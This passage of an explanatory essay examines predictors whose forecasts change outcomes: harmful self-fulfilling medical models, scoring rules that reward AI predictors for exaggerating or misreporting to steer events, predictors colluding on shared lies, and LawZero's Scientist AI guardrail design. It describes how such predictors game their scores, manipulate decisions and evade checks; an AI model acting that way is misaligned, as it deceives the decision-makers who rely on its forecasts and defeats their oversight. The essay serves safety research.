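In medicine, a correct prediction can lead doctors to withhold a treatment that would have helped their patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. It then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival.

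Patients with fast-growing tumours generally die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withdrawing it from the patients it helps and still giving it to patients who get only the side effects.

The following numbers are invented. Half of the patients have one type of tumour and half have the other, and the hospital treats anyone whose predicted survival is above 60%.

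| Tumour growth | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated | Model's prediction | Survival after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% (treated) |
| Fast | 50% | 30% | 50% | 30% (untreated) |

Overall survival falls from 60% to 50%, yet the model appears to improve. Hospitals commonly judge such models by discrimination, or how well they separate patients who will have an outcome from those who will not. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because withdrawing treatment has widened the gap between the groups. The average Brier penalty stays at 0.23.

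The general result of van Amsterdam and colleagues assumes a deliberately simple set-up. Patients either get a single treatment or do not, and the outcome and the one patient characteristic each have two possible values. Before deployment, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold, so treatment changes for only one of the two groups. The mix of patients stays the same.

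Under these assumptions, if the outcome is a good one such as survival and the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of it, the AUC cannot fall after deployment, however well or badly the model performed on past data. If the hospital previously treated everyone, and treatment helps the group that loses it, deployment also harms that group. In numerical experiments, some models were harmful even without extreme treatment effects, and some of these gained more than 0.1 in AUC.

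A rise in AUC can also be a good sign. Its meaning depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now.

| Patients treated after deployment | Previous policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those likely to do well | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
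| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The last row covers many preventive programmes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted and offers them extra care. If the care works, the high-risk patients stay out of hospital and the predictions look wrong. An administrator who judged the model by its AUC might then withdraw it, even though it was helping to prevent readmissions.

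"Harmful" here refers only to the predicted outcome. It leaves out the benefits of sparing patients side effects or giving a scarce ventilator to someone else. A hospital might reasonably accept slightly lower survival in exchange for either benefit. That would not excuse the radiotherapy policy, under which the patients who suffer the side effects are the ones who gain nothing from treatment.

### What calibration can and cannot catch

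In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would flag the model, because it predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their set-up, a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if it changes no outcomes. If a group's predicted survival matched its real survival both before and after deployment, its survival did not change, so either its treatment stayed the same or the change made no difference. Such a model does no harm but is useless for deciding whom to treat.

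A calibrated model can still lead to harm within a group of patients that it does not distinguish between. Suppose that radiotherapy raises survival from 40% to 60% for half of the patients with fast-growing tumours, and lowers it from 60% to 40% for the other half. Average survival is 50% with or without radiotherapy, so the model stays calibrated if the hospital withdraws the treatment, even though half of the group is worse off. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) makes a similar point about decisions based on a risk threshold. If predictions are calibrated, such decisions are on average at least as good as treating everyone or no one, as measured by the usual net benefit, but individual subgroups can still be worse off. Calibration is also hard to establish when patient data are detailed, because many predicted probabilities then apply to only one patient.

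Retraining, the common response to lost calibration, makes matters worse. If the hospital retrains its model on the new data, the model predicts 30% for fast-growing tumours and 70% for slow-growing ones. It is calibrated again, its AUC is still 0.70, and its Brier penalty has fallen to 0.21. The 60% threshold leads to the same decisions as before, so further retraining changes nothing. "Performative Prediction" (Perdomo et al.) calls such a model stable. Ten more patients in every hundred die within six months than before the hospital had a model, and the hospital can't detect this from the model's accuracy on current data.

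A harmful policy of this kind could last for years. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model used to decide who may receive ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors do not offer ECMO to patients if the model predicts a chance of survival below 10%, as it does for people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Excluding them may lower their survival further. If ECMO later improves enough to help these patients, nobody will notice, because none of them receive it.

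Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore want hospitals to monitor treatment decisions and patient outcomes as well as accuracy. They think the best test is to give the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They criticise American and European medicines regulators for guidance that focuses on predictive performance.

### Faults of the predictor or faults of use

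Supporters of consequence-blind predictors can reply that the predictor answered correctly in each of these cases and that people then misused the answer. Bengio and colleagues limit their own safety argument in a similar way. It covers harm that arises from goals within the predictor, but not honest mistakes or harm by people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor.

The reply works well when someone can keep the forecast private. A regulator that learned of the 0.60 forecast could use it to decide whether the bank needed a guarantee. A hospital choosing whom to follow up after discharge needs to know each patient's risk without follow-up, even though it hopes to lower that risk.

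It also partly explains the radiotherapy case. A predictor could have estimated each group's survival with and without treatment while still ignoring the effects of its own output. Doctors would have seen survival of 50% with treatment and 30% without for fast-growing tumours, and 70% either way for slow-growing ones, and would have known whom to treat. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models of this kind, although building them requires large randomised trials or records of everything that affected both treatment and survival. Conditional forecasts, discussed later, extend the idea. The harm came from asking for a patient's prognosis when the decision depended on the benefit of treatment. The doctors followed the protocol for which the hospital had built the model, so the fault lay in the design.

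In the bank example, the forecast itself is the treatment. To decide whether to publish 0.60, the regulator needs to know how depositors would react to that figure and to the alternatives. A predictor that only forecasts what would happen if nobody read its forecast leaves this information out. Labeling the forecast "assumes that nobody reads it" would be honest, but the regulator still wouldn't know which way depositors would move. Careful use cannot make up for the missing information, so the reply fails here.

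Cleaner training data would not supply it either. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, which is a milder version of hiding some answers. This could keep the radiotherapy model's prediction for fast-growing tumours at 50% instead of letting it fall to 30%. But 50% is already below the threshold, so those patients would still lose their treatment. At the bank, the same method would keep the 0.60 that starts the run.

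The bank example also doesn't show that a consequence-blind predictor does less harm than one that seeks the best score. In the original version, depositors run whichever predictor makes the forecast. In the variant where a panic raises the chance of failure only to 0.90, the score-seeking predictor calms depositors, while the consequence-blind predictor's published forecast of 0.60 still causes a run.

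The better argument for consequence-blindness is that score-seeking becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. A consequence-blind predictor causes a bank run only if its honest figure happens to frighten depositors. A score-seeking predictor searches for a figure that will make depositors act in ways that raise its score, and a more capable predictor searches more effectively. This is a good reason not to reward a predictor for its influence, but it is not a reason to leave that influence out of the forecast. Bengio and colleagues want an honest predictor to forecast the effects of its own published answers without having any stake in them. The regulator, a separate model or the predictor itself has to estimate those effects before publication.

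## How a predictor that accounts for its influence can be kept honest

A predictor that can estimate its own influence can also exploit it. Anyone who relies on those estimates, such as the bank's regulator, therefore needs a scoring method that rewards honesty most. Ordinary proper scores don't do this. Researchers have found methods that do, but each depends on assumptions that may not hold in practice.

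### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually wrong

The second bank showed that a predictor can gain by exaggerating. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that some misreporting is normal. The paper considers an expert, human or machine, who knows the response function R and wants the highest expected score. The person asking for the forecast does not know R. A forecast is honest if it matches what the expert believes after announcing it, so the honest forecasts are the fixed points of R.

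For a yes-or-no event, every proper score has the form

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

Here S is the expected score for forecasting p when the real chance is q, and higher scores are better. G(p) is the expected score when the forecast and the real chance are both p. G is convex, and g is its slope.

If the forecast affects the event, q becomes R(p). Raising the forecast slightly then changes the expected score at the rate

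g′(p)(R(p) − p) + g(p)R′(p).

The first term is the gain from bringing the forecast closer to the real chance, and the second is the gain from moving the real chance itself. Unless the best forecast is 0 or 1, the two terms cancel there, which gives

p − R(p) = g(p)R′(p) / g′(p).

The left side is the forecast's error. It is zero only if a small change in the forecast would not change the outcome, or if the forecast is at a point where G is flat, which is 0.5 for the Brier score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if R is smooth and drawn at random from a broad class of functions, the probability of such a coincidence is zero.

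Under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast p exceeds the real chance of failure, R(p), by (p − ½)R′(p). If a bank's depositors react only mildly to the forecast, with R(p) = 0.64 + 0.2p, the only correct forecast is 0.80, which has an expected penalty of 0.16. But a forecast of 0.90 scores best, because it raises the real chance of failure to 0.82 and so lowers the expected penalty to 0.154. The predictor therefore overstates the chance of failure by eight percentage points.

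Switching to another strictly proper score does not solve the problem. Suppose every forecast came true, so R(p) = p. Because G curves upwards, for any forecast p* between 0 and 1, there is another forecast with a higher expected score. If R then changes very slightly so that p* is the only correct forecast, the other forecast's expected score barely changes, so that forecast still beats p* even though it is now incorrect.

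In the paper's example, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. Because readers react to the forecast, 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. But a predictor that minimizes its expected Brier score would publish 100% instead of any of these. That forecast makes the real chance of a run 94.6% and gives an expected score of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for either 10% or 90%.

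### How large the error can get

The same equation limits the error. If the real chance never moves by more than L times the change in the forecast, the forecast with the best Brier score differs from the real chance by at most L/2. For the bank with mild depositors, L is 0.2, so the limit is ten percentage points. For the logarithmic score, which equals the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, the limit is smaller, at about 0.22L. If L is below 1, the forecast's distance from the one correct forecast is also limited, to these same figures divided by 1 − L. If L is 1 or more, this second limit does not hold.

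In simulations of yes-or-no events with a linear R, the worst errors reached these limits for slopes up to 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues also generated random response functions for events with five possible outcomes. Across the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring forecast missed the real probabilities by an average of 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance across all five outcomes. A quarter of these forecasts missed by more than 0.138. Because these figures come from simulations, they show that large errors are possible but not how often they would occur in the real world.

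For yes-or-no events, a score can be designed to make the error arbitrarily small if its designer knows L, but it makes accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. An expert might win millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and only a few cents near one-half, and a model trained this way might forecast well only where the reward for accuracy was large. The paper proves that every score with this guarantee has the same defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

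Even a scoring rule that nearly eliminates error rewards the predictor more for some correct forecasts than for others. For a yes-or-no event, the highest or the lowest correct forecast always scores best.

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore turn to training methods that hold the real chance fixed while the forecast adjusts to it, as repeated retraining and stopped gradients do. They add two more methods, no-regret learning and prediction markets. In no-regret learning, a predictor makes a long series of forecasts and compares each score with the best score available given the real chance that the forecast produced. The average shortfall shrinks to zero if and only if the average error does. In a prediction market where no trader has much influence on the price, no trader can gain much by moving the outcome, and the price settles close to a fixed point.

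With these methods too, the original bank could end up with either 0.05 or 0.99, unless something else selects the value, such as the audited code in the Scientist AI proposal discussed in the next section.

### Forecasting the outcome of each reaction

A conditional forecast gives what would happen after each possible reaction instead of a single number. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows when this guarantees that a correct forecast exists.

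In a simplified example from the Covid pandemic, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above one-half. Distancing always leads to few cases, and its absence always leads to many. A forecast above one-half therefore makes the real chance of many cases 0, and a forecast of one-half or lower makes it 1, so no single forecast can be correct.

Now suppose the forecaster publicly predicts many cases without distancing and few cases with it. Policymakers impose distancing because it has fewer predicted cases, and few cases follow. The forecast for distancing has come true, and the forecast for no distancing is also correct, although it will never be tested.

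The pair works because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the decision about distancing. Boeken and colleagues call a target forecast-invariant if

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where Y is the outcome, A is the reaction and do(F) means that someone publishes forecast F. In words, once the reaction is known, it makes no further difference to the outcome which forecast was published. There is then exactly one correct conditional forecast.

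They also prove a converse. Suppose we know only a causal diagram, which shows what can affect what. A correct conditional forecast is then guaranteed to exist only if the listed reactions block every path from the forecast to the outcome. If any path bypasses them, some world consistent with the diagram has no correct conditional forecast.

Conditional forecasts also make retraining much better behaved. If the target is forecast-invariant, every listed reaction has some chance of occurring, and the model is flexible enough to fit the truth, then a single round of retraining produces the correct forecast and further rounds leave it unchanged. (The Covid example fails the second condition, because its policymakers never hesitate.)

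For the original bank, a conditional forecast would give a 5% chance of failure if depositors stay calm and 99% if they run. Both figures are correct whether or not depositors run, but the regulator would not know whether publishing them would start a run. It would learn more by privately asking the predictor for the chance of failure under each of its options, such as publishing nothing, publishing a forecast of 5% or publishing a forecast of 60%. This gives the regulator influence transparency, and it works as long as the answers affect the bank only through what the regulator does.

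### Decision rules that invite misreporting

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, the predictor may have no reason to report it. Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. Suppose the regulator must choose between two rescue plans and always picks the one that looks better. Plan A has a 50% chance of succeeding, and plan B has a 25% chance. If the predictor reports honestly, the regulator chooses A, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the predictor says A has only a 20% chance, the regulator chooses B, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19. The lie goes undetected because the regulator never tries plan A.

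Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric score solves this problem for a lone predictor when the decision-maker always takes the best-looking action. A symmetric score treats all outcomes alike, so its designer does not have to say which ones are good. Boeken and colleagues add that if decisions can depend on forecasts in more complicated ways, a predictor may gain by misreporting its forecast even for the action the decision-maker takes.

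*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hypothetical intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. No forecast for these patients is correct, because a forecast above 70% lowers their risk to 20% and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. Ordinary training makes the forecast swing back and forth across the threshold. A predictor that found the best-scoring forecast would predict exactly 70%, so these patients would get no extra care and 90% of them would die.

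Asking for conditional forecasts does not help if the unit relies on one predictor, as the expected Brier penalties show.

| Forecast death rate without extra care | Forecast death rate with extra care | What the unit does | Real death rate | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% (true) | Gives extra care | 20% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 95% (false) | Withholds it | 90% | 0.09 |

The predictor does better by making extra care look useless. Its record would look excellent, because its forecast for the treatment that patients actually receive is correct.

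One remedy is to reward the predictor according to how well the decision turns out. Boeken and colleagues build on work by Oesterheld and Conitzer by adding a bonus for accuracy, which must be too small to make a worse decision worthwhile. In intensive care, suppose the predictor receives 1 for each survivor plus a bonus of 0.5 × (1 − Brier penalty). Honest reporting then earns an average of 1.22 per patient (0.8 + 0.42), while the lie in the table earns 0.555 (0.1 + 0.455). The designer has to put a value on every outcome and know roughly how much the options differ in value. Hudson objects that people often cannot specify their values this well, and that some outcomes might change what they want or what they report. Such a reward also gives the predictor a stake in events, which a system that only answers questions was supposed to avoid.

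Another remedy is to remove the reward for predictability. In the Brier penalty, that reward comes entirely from the uncertainty term, q(1 − q). Boeken and colleagues therefore propose scoring only the other term, (p − q)². Nobody knows q, but an examiner who sees n similar cases after the same forecast and the same reaction can estimate the term as

(p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1),

where p̂ is the share of cases in which the event happened. The estimate is right on average even when n is as small as 2. At the original bank, 0.05 and 0.99 would both have an expected penalty of zero, so the predictor would no longer gain from a run.

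This works for hospital patients, but not for an event that happens once, such as a treaty. Even in the intensive-care case, it gives the predictor no incentive to choose the honest forecast over the false one in the table. Both would have an expected penalty of zero, because nobody tests the claim about extra care.

The decision-maker could close this gap by choosing at random, with some chance of picking each option, and weighting the scores to compensate. But the unit would then sometimes have to withhold care it believed would save the patient.

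### Making two predictors compete

Hudson proposes scoring two predictors against each other. Both forecast the result of each action the decision-maker could take. After the decision-maker acts, each predictor receives its own score minus the other's. With more than two predictors, each receives its own score minus the average of the others'. In both cases, the final scores add up to zero.

Under this arrangement, a predictor gains nothing by steering the decision towards an action whose outcome is easy to predict, because its rival can predict that outcome just as easily. It can still gain by predicting the outcome of the chosen action more accurately than its rival.

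The decision-maker also needs a suitable rule for combining the forecasts. In Hudson's main theorem, the decision-maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast any predictor gives for it. Suppose both predictors correctly forecast that 90% of intensive-care patients will die without extra care. Their expected scores then depend on their forecasts of the death rate with extra care.

| Predictor 1's forecast with extra care | Predictor 2's forecast with extra care | What the unit does | Predictor 1's score | Predictor 2's score |
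|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Gives extra care | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 20% | Gives extra care | −0.5625 | +0.5625 |
| 95% | 95% | Withholds it | 0 | 0 |

If both predictors give dishonest forecasts, either can gain by switching to an honest one, because the unit will then give extra care and expose the other's error. So the third row is not an equilibrium, but the first row is, meaning that neither predictor can do better there by changing its own forecast.

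The rule also protects against predictors who exaggerate a plan's chances. If one predictor claimed that rescue plan B had an 80% chance of success, the regulator would choose B, and a rival who had honestly said 25% would win.

The theorem assumes at least two predictors that all know the true probabilities. Under a zero-sum score of this kind and the most-favourable-forecast rule, it is an equilibrium for every predictor to report honestly. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action they would most prefer if they knew the true probabilities, and all the predictors report honestly about that action. Hudson also proves that any symmetric score with this guarantee must have the same zero-sum form, so developers who want this incentive have to build it in deliberately.

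The guarantee is weaker for actions that nobody takes. A predictor loses nothing by lying slightly about them, although a large lie could let its rival get the action chosen and gain from the error. If the decision-maker randomises among the actions they find acceptable, predictors have a strict incentive to be honest about all of them. With only one predictor, the decision-maker would have to include even terrible actions in the random choice.

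Hudson tested the idea in an artificial world with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random settings determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences usually chose the actions that looked best. Hudson deliberately trained the predictors with a full gradient, which rewarded them for influencing the decision.

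Without competition, the predictors became most accurate about the actions the decision-maker took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first, then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all actions kept rising, and the decision-maker ended up significantly better off. This held both when a predictor competed against an exact copy of itself and when Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts.

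In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to steer. Competition between slightly different forecasts eliminated this behaviour faster and more completely than removing the reward for it. Competition against an exact copy did about as well as removing the reward, because the two methods adjust the network in nearly the same way. The experiments show that the incentive works on small networks that training pushes directly towards steering, but they don't test a system capable enough to plan around its training.

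### Where the guarantees run out

Both conditional forecasts and Hudson's theorem depend on the list of actions or reactions. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants but not about the dishes. A predictor could still steer the diner towards a cheap meal by forecasting that they won't enjoy the meal. More detailed lists give the predictor fewer ways to do this. Searching them need not be slow, because the decision-maker can repeatedly split the options in half and ask about each half, so a million options take about twenty comparisons.

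Even a long list does not cover reactions that nobody thought of. A forecast about the bank might list what depositors could do but leave out other banks, which might read it and stop lending to the troubled one. The forecast would then affect the outcome through a reaction not on the list, and a correct answer might no longer exist. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. It is easiest to defend when the forecast goes privately to one decision-maker with a few clear options, and hardest when anyone can read it.

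The zero-sum score is vulnerable to collusion. Predictors that care only about their scores cannot all gain by colluding, because the total is always zero. But in the intensive-care table, two predictors that tell the same lie each score zero, as they would by telling the truth. If the lie serves another goal they share, the score gives them no reason to abandon it as long as each trusts the other to keep lying. Two copies of one model might not need to communicate, because if each reasons that the other will report whatever it reports, neither expects to gain by correcting a shared lie.

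Using unrelated models would make the predictors less likely to act together, but the theorem assumes that all the predictors have the same information. Suppose one predictor has no information and always predicts 50%. Its Brier penalty is 0.25 whatever happens, so subtracting its score from a better-informed predictor's score does not cancel the latter's gain from an easy question. Developers may therefore have to choose between copies that could act together and different models that don't have the same information.

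If the decision-maker averages the forecasts of three or more predictors, one honest predictor may be unable to correct a shared mistake about the best action. Hudson (2024), in an earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, proves that the guarantee holds again if groups of predictors can change their forecasts together, because they can then expose a dishonest predictor and share the gain.

The last difficulty is that these results show which forecasts earn the best score, but not whether a system trained on data about past events will pursue that score after deployment. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that such a system might never learn to treat its influence as a way to improve its score. If it then tried to match its forecast to a world that reacts to the forecast, it could settle only at a fixed point. Hudson, by contrast, says steering could arise from training on historical data,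 since the system might later recognise that it can affect outcomes.

Scoring predictors against each other on historical data would not be enough to keep them honest. When forecasts cannot change the decision, a predictor cannot affect its rival's score, so subtracting that score leaves its incentives unchanged. Developers would have to include cases in which forecasts do change decisions, perhaps with simulated decision-makers like Hudson's. Even then, a system might learn to be honest only in situations that resemble those simulations.

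## The Scientist AI proposal: a disinterested predictor inside inspectable code

Most of the training methods described so far let chance or the predictor determine which of several correct forecasts gets published. The Scientist AI proposal gives that choice to ordinary program code that people can read. The predictor inside the code would forecast the effects of its own answers but gain nothing from those effects.

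The proposal comes from LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal whose scientific director is the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. Bengio and colleagues set out the design in a June 2026 paper, which they revised in July. The paper gives a specification and a safety argument but does not describe a working system.

The Scientist AI proposal responds to a worry that current language models may acquire goals that nobody specified, which the paper calls implicit agency. Both steps of their training may produce such goals. Developers first train the models to imitate human text, which is full of people pursuing goals. They then train them to give answers that people approve of, which rewards a model for its effect on the reader. Flattering users is a mild form of implicit agency.

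### Sorting facts from claims

The first stage, contextualization, turns raw sources into records that are true as written. Software would label each record as either a fact or a communication act. Facts are direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven theorems. Nearly everything else is a communication act, meaning a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* classes the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 as a fact, and a prediction that the world will warm by at least 1.5°C by 2035 only as someone's claim.

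*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an earlier overview from LawZero, gives the example of an internet flooded with statements that the Earth is flat. A language model trained on that text would tend to repeat the statements. A predictor trained on sorted records would learn more about the people who write them, without necessarily treating the statements as true.

A system that learned only who said what would still be an imitator. For each record of someone claiming X, training must therefore also include "X is true" as an unknown whose probability the predictor estimates. Bengio and colleagues expect this to work because one fact can explain many claims. If a compound is toxic, that fact explains laboratory reports, safety warnings and news stories in several languages, whereas a model made up only of claims would need a separate explanation for each. They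 present this as an assumption that developers should test.

### Training towards a posterior

In the second stage, developers train a neural network, Q, to estimate the probability of any statement y given a context x. The target is the Bayesian posterior

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D),

where D is the sorted data and P₀ is a prior, a starting set of probabilities over possible causal models of the world that favours simpler ones. Bengio and colleagues call this target honest because only the prior and the data determine it. It can still be wrong if the data are poor.

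For harder questions, a second network, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof or a possible cause. The predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system averages over several sets of statements. It can return these statements with its answer as an explanation trace. For the bank, a trace might include "the largest borrowers have stopped paying", with a probability.

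This form of model transparency goes further than a list of reasons written after the fact, because the statements help determine the answer. The Explainer does not need to be trustworthy. Fornasiere and colleagues compare it to someone who offers a proof, and the predictor to someone who checks it.

### From the toxin question to a refusal

In the third stage, code called the scaffold determines what leaves the system. LawZero gives the example of a user who enters the statement that steps X, Y and Z will yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin.

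1. The scaffold asks the predictor how likely the statement is to be true. The answer is 55%, which the user does not yet see.
2. The scaffold asks how likely a harmful event would be if it released that figure. The system's designers have defined the event in advance. The answer is 30%.
3. The scaffold asks how likely the same event would be if it released nothing.
4. The scaffold compares the two risks. Releasing the figure would add too much risk, so the user receives only the symbol "noprediction".

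This check is the guardrail. LawZero gives no figure for the third step, but the result depends on it. If H is the harmful event, the guardrail calculates

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | no release),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The scaffold withholds the answer if this increase reaches a threshold, α.

Suppose α is 0.5 and the chance of harm if the scaffold releases the figure is 30%. If the chance without an answer is 10%, releasing the figure raises the log-odds by 1.35, so the scaffold refuses. If the chance is already 28%, perhaps because the user can check the recipe elsewhere, the increase is only about 0.10, and the scaffold confirms that the recipe has a 55% chance of working. The guardrail measures how much danger the answer adds, however dangerous the situation already is. Using log-odds also makes it sensitive to rare disasters. A rise from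 one in a million to one in a hundred thousand counts as 2.3, more than the rise from 10% to 30%.

The rule assumes that silence is the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis. The guardrail is also not an independent check on the predictor, because its harm estimates come from the same kind of predictor, and in the safety proof from the same one. If that predictor underestimates harm, the guardrail will let harmful answers through.

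### Training that gives no reward for consequences

Under consequence-invariant training, developers may not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its published answers cause or might cause. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also rules out choosing among saved versions of a predictor by their error after deployment, because that could reward a version for steering events towards its predictions.

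LawZero compares the danger to a Brazilian footballer who forecasts that Brazil will lose and then deliberately plays badly. A forecaster graded only on matches already played would gain nothing by playing badly. The predictor must still answer questions about the effects of its forecasts, but training grades those answers against what the fixed data imply. If developers later observe the real effects, they may add them to the data for a new predictor.

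Formally, consequence-invariant training must satisfy a symmetry. If we swap possible futures with others that are equally likely under the prior, and leave the past unchanged, each predictor has a counterpart that treats the swapped futures as the original treated the unswapped ones. Training must give both predictors the same score and be equally likely to change them in corresponding ways. Training that favoured predictors for bringing about one future over an equally likely one would break this symmetry.

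The paper illustrates the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. Its chance of moving right equals the published forecast when that forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is correct, so a predictor could make either direction more likely without losing accuracy.

Swapping left and right around zero exchanges positions 3 and −3. If a predictor with the required symmetry forecasts a 70% chance of moving right from 3, it must therefore forecast a 30% chance of moving right from −3. It cannot steer the marker towards 5 from every position, because 3 and −3 are both left of 5 and would both need forecasts above 50%. It could still steer the marker towards zero, which the swap leaves in place.

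The protection's strength depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether the predictor's questions can express them, which the paper does not analyse. The exact posterior has the required symmetry, but a partly trained network almost certainly will not, because its errors will be uneven. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the training process, rather than every network it produces, to have this symmetry. They acknowledge that this is hard to test or certify from a system's outside behaviour. They have also not fully worked out how the formal symmetry relates to the informal ban on rewarding consequences.

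### Treating publication as an intervention

When the scaffold queries the predictor about what would happen if the scaffold published a 99% chance of failure, the predictor must not treat that figure as evidence that the bank was already weak, because it is only a trial value.

Bengio and colleagues therefore treat publication as an intervention, written do(publish q). The intervention may change the predictor's estimates of the future but not of the past. The predictor estimates what would follow from each answer the scaffold might publish, unlike a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer.

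A perfect predictor would give the scaffold these estimates for the original bank.

| Scaffold's action | Predicted chance of failure | Change in log-odds compared with silence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish nothing | 0.60 | 0 |
| Publish 0.05 | 0.05 | −3.35 |
| Publish 0.60 | 0.99 | +4.19 |
| Publish 0.99 | 0.99 | +4.19 |

The scaffold looks for a figure q that satisfies

q = Q(failure | do(publish q)).

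Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.99 for the probability of a bank failure would both be accurate if published. If the designers count a bank failure as harm, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the forecasts of 0.60 and 0.99. The scaffold can publish the forecast of 0.05, and the depositors stay calm.

The result depends on the predictor being right about the depositors. If they would run at any figure above 0.04, publishing 0.05 would cause a run that the guardrail failed to foresee. Fornasiere and colleagues call answering such "if you were to output q" questions accurately an open problem. Past data rarely show what different forecasts would have done in the same situation. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

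Sometimes no figure satisfies the condition. In the earlier traffic example, all drivers avoid a road once the published chance of a jam reaches 0.5. The paper lets the scaffold publish the figure that comes closest to being correct. Here that figure is 0.5, but once it is published, the real chance of a jam is 0.1. The scaffold would then be publishing a number that differs from its own predictor's estimate.

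### Who chooses among correct forecasts

The paper requires the scaffold to choose among fixed points by explicit, audited criteria. These may include calibration on past data, how closely a forecast agrees with its predicted effect, and a lower predicted chance of harm. In the bank example, forecasts of 0.05 and 0.99 agree equally well with their effects, so the scaffold has to choose between them by predicted harm.

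The code then steers the depositors, but by a rule that auditors can read. The designers still have to define harm, which is a milder version of the problem that supporters of consequence-blindness hoped to avoid. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. That is plausible when the scaffold chooses between two numbers, but less so when it chooses among thousands of possible written answers, because the lowest of many harm estimates is likely to be an underestimate.

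LawZero's earlier overview suggested a rule that ignores consequences, such as choosing the forecast that "commits the least about the future". Such a rule could cause a bank run. In the variant where a panic raises the chance of failure only to 0.90, the two correct forecasts are 0.05 and 0.90. If committing least means staying closest to even odds, the rule would choose 0.90.

Heitzig, who works at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, wants to eliminate the choice between self-fulfilling predictions. He imagines a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Investors will read the answer, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each become correct if announced. A system that picks one of them is deciding something about her future, and her question gives it no basis for the choice.

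He proposes reporting the smallest set of probabilities that contains exactly those that could result if readers acted on the whole set, on any part of it, or on no answer at all. Such a set always exists. If the answer must be a range, then under mild conditions it runs from the probability if no answer is given to the correct forecast reached by starting there and repeatedly updating the published figure.

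At the bank, that range would be 0.60 to 0.99. If depositors react to a range as they would to the figures inside it, they will run on the bank. Heitzig also describes a wider version that includes every correct forecast, but its range of 0.05 to 0.99 would be of little use to the regulator. A rule that leaves the system no choice can still do harm, and a rule that favors less harm does better here.

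That comparison is easy because almost everyone wants to avoid a bank run. Heitzig's objection is stronger when people disagree about which outcome is better, as they do about a treaty to slow down AI, because whoever defines harm then decides which forecast appears. He presents his method as a possible criterion for LawZero's scaffold. He also suggests that the guardrail could use a range of harm estimates and act on the upper end.

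The requirement lets auditors check how the code selects a forecast, but it does not oblige the scaffold to show depositors that a forecast of 0.99 would also have been correct. LawZero's design would produce the information needed for influence transparency, but the operator would still have to disclose it.

### What the safety bound says

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. At every step of training,

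Pr(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

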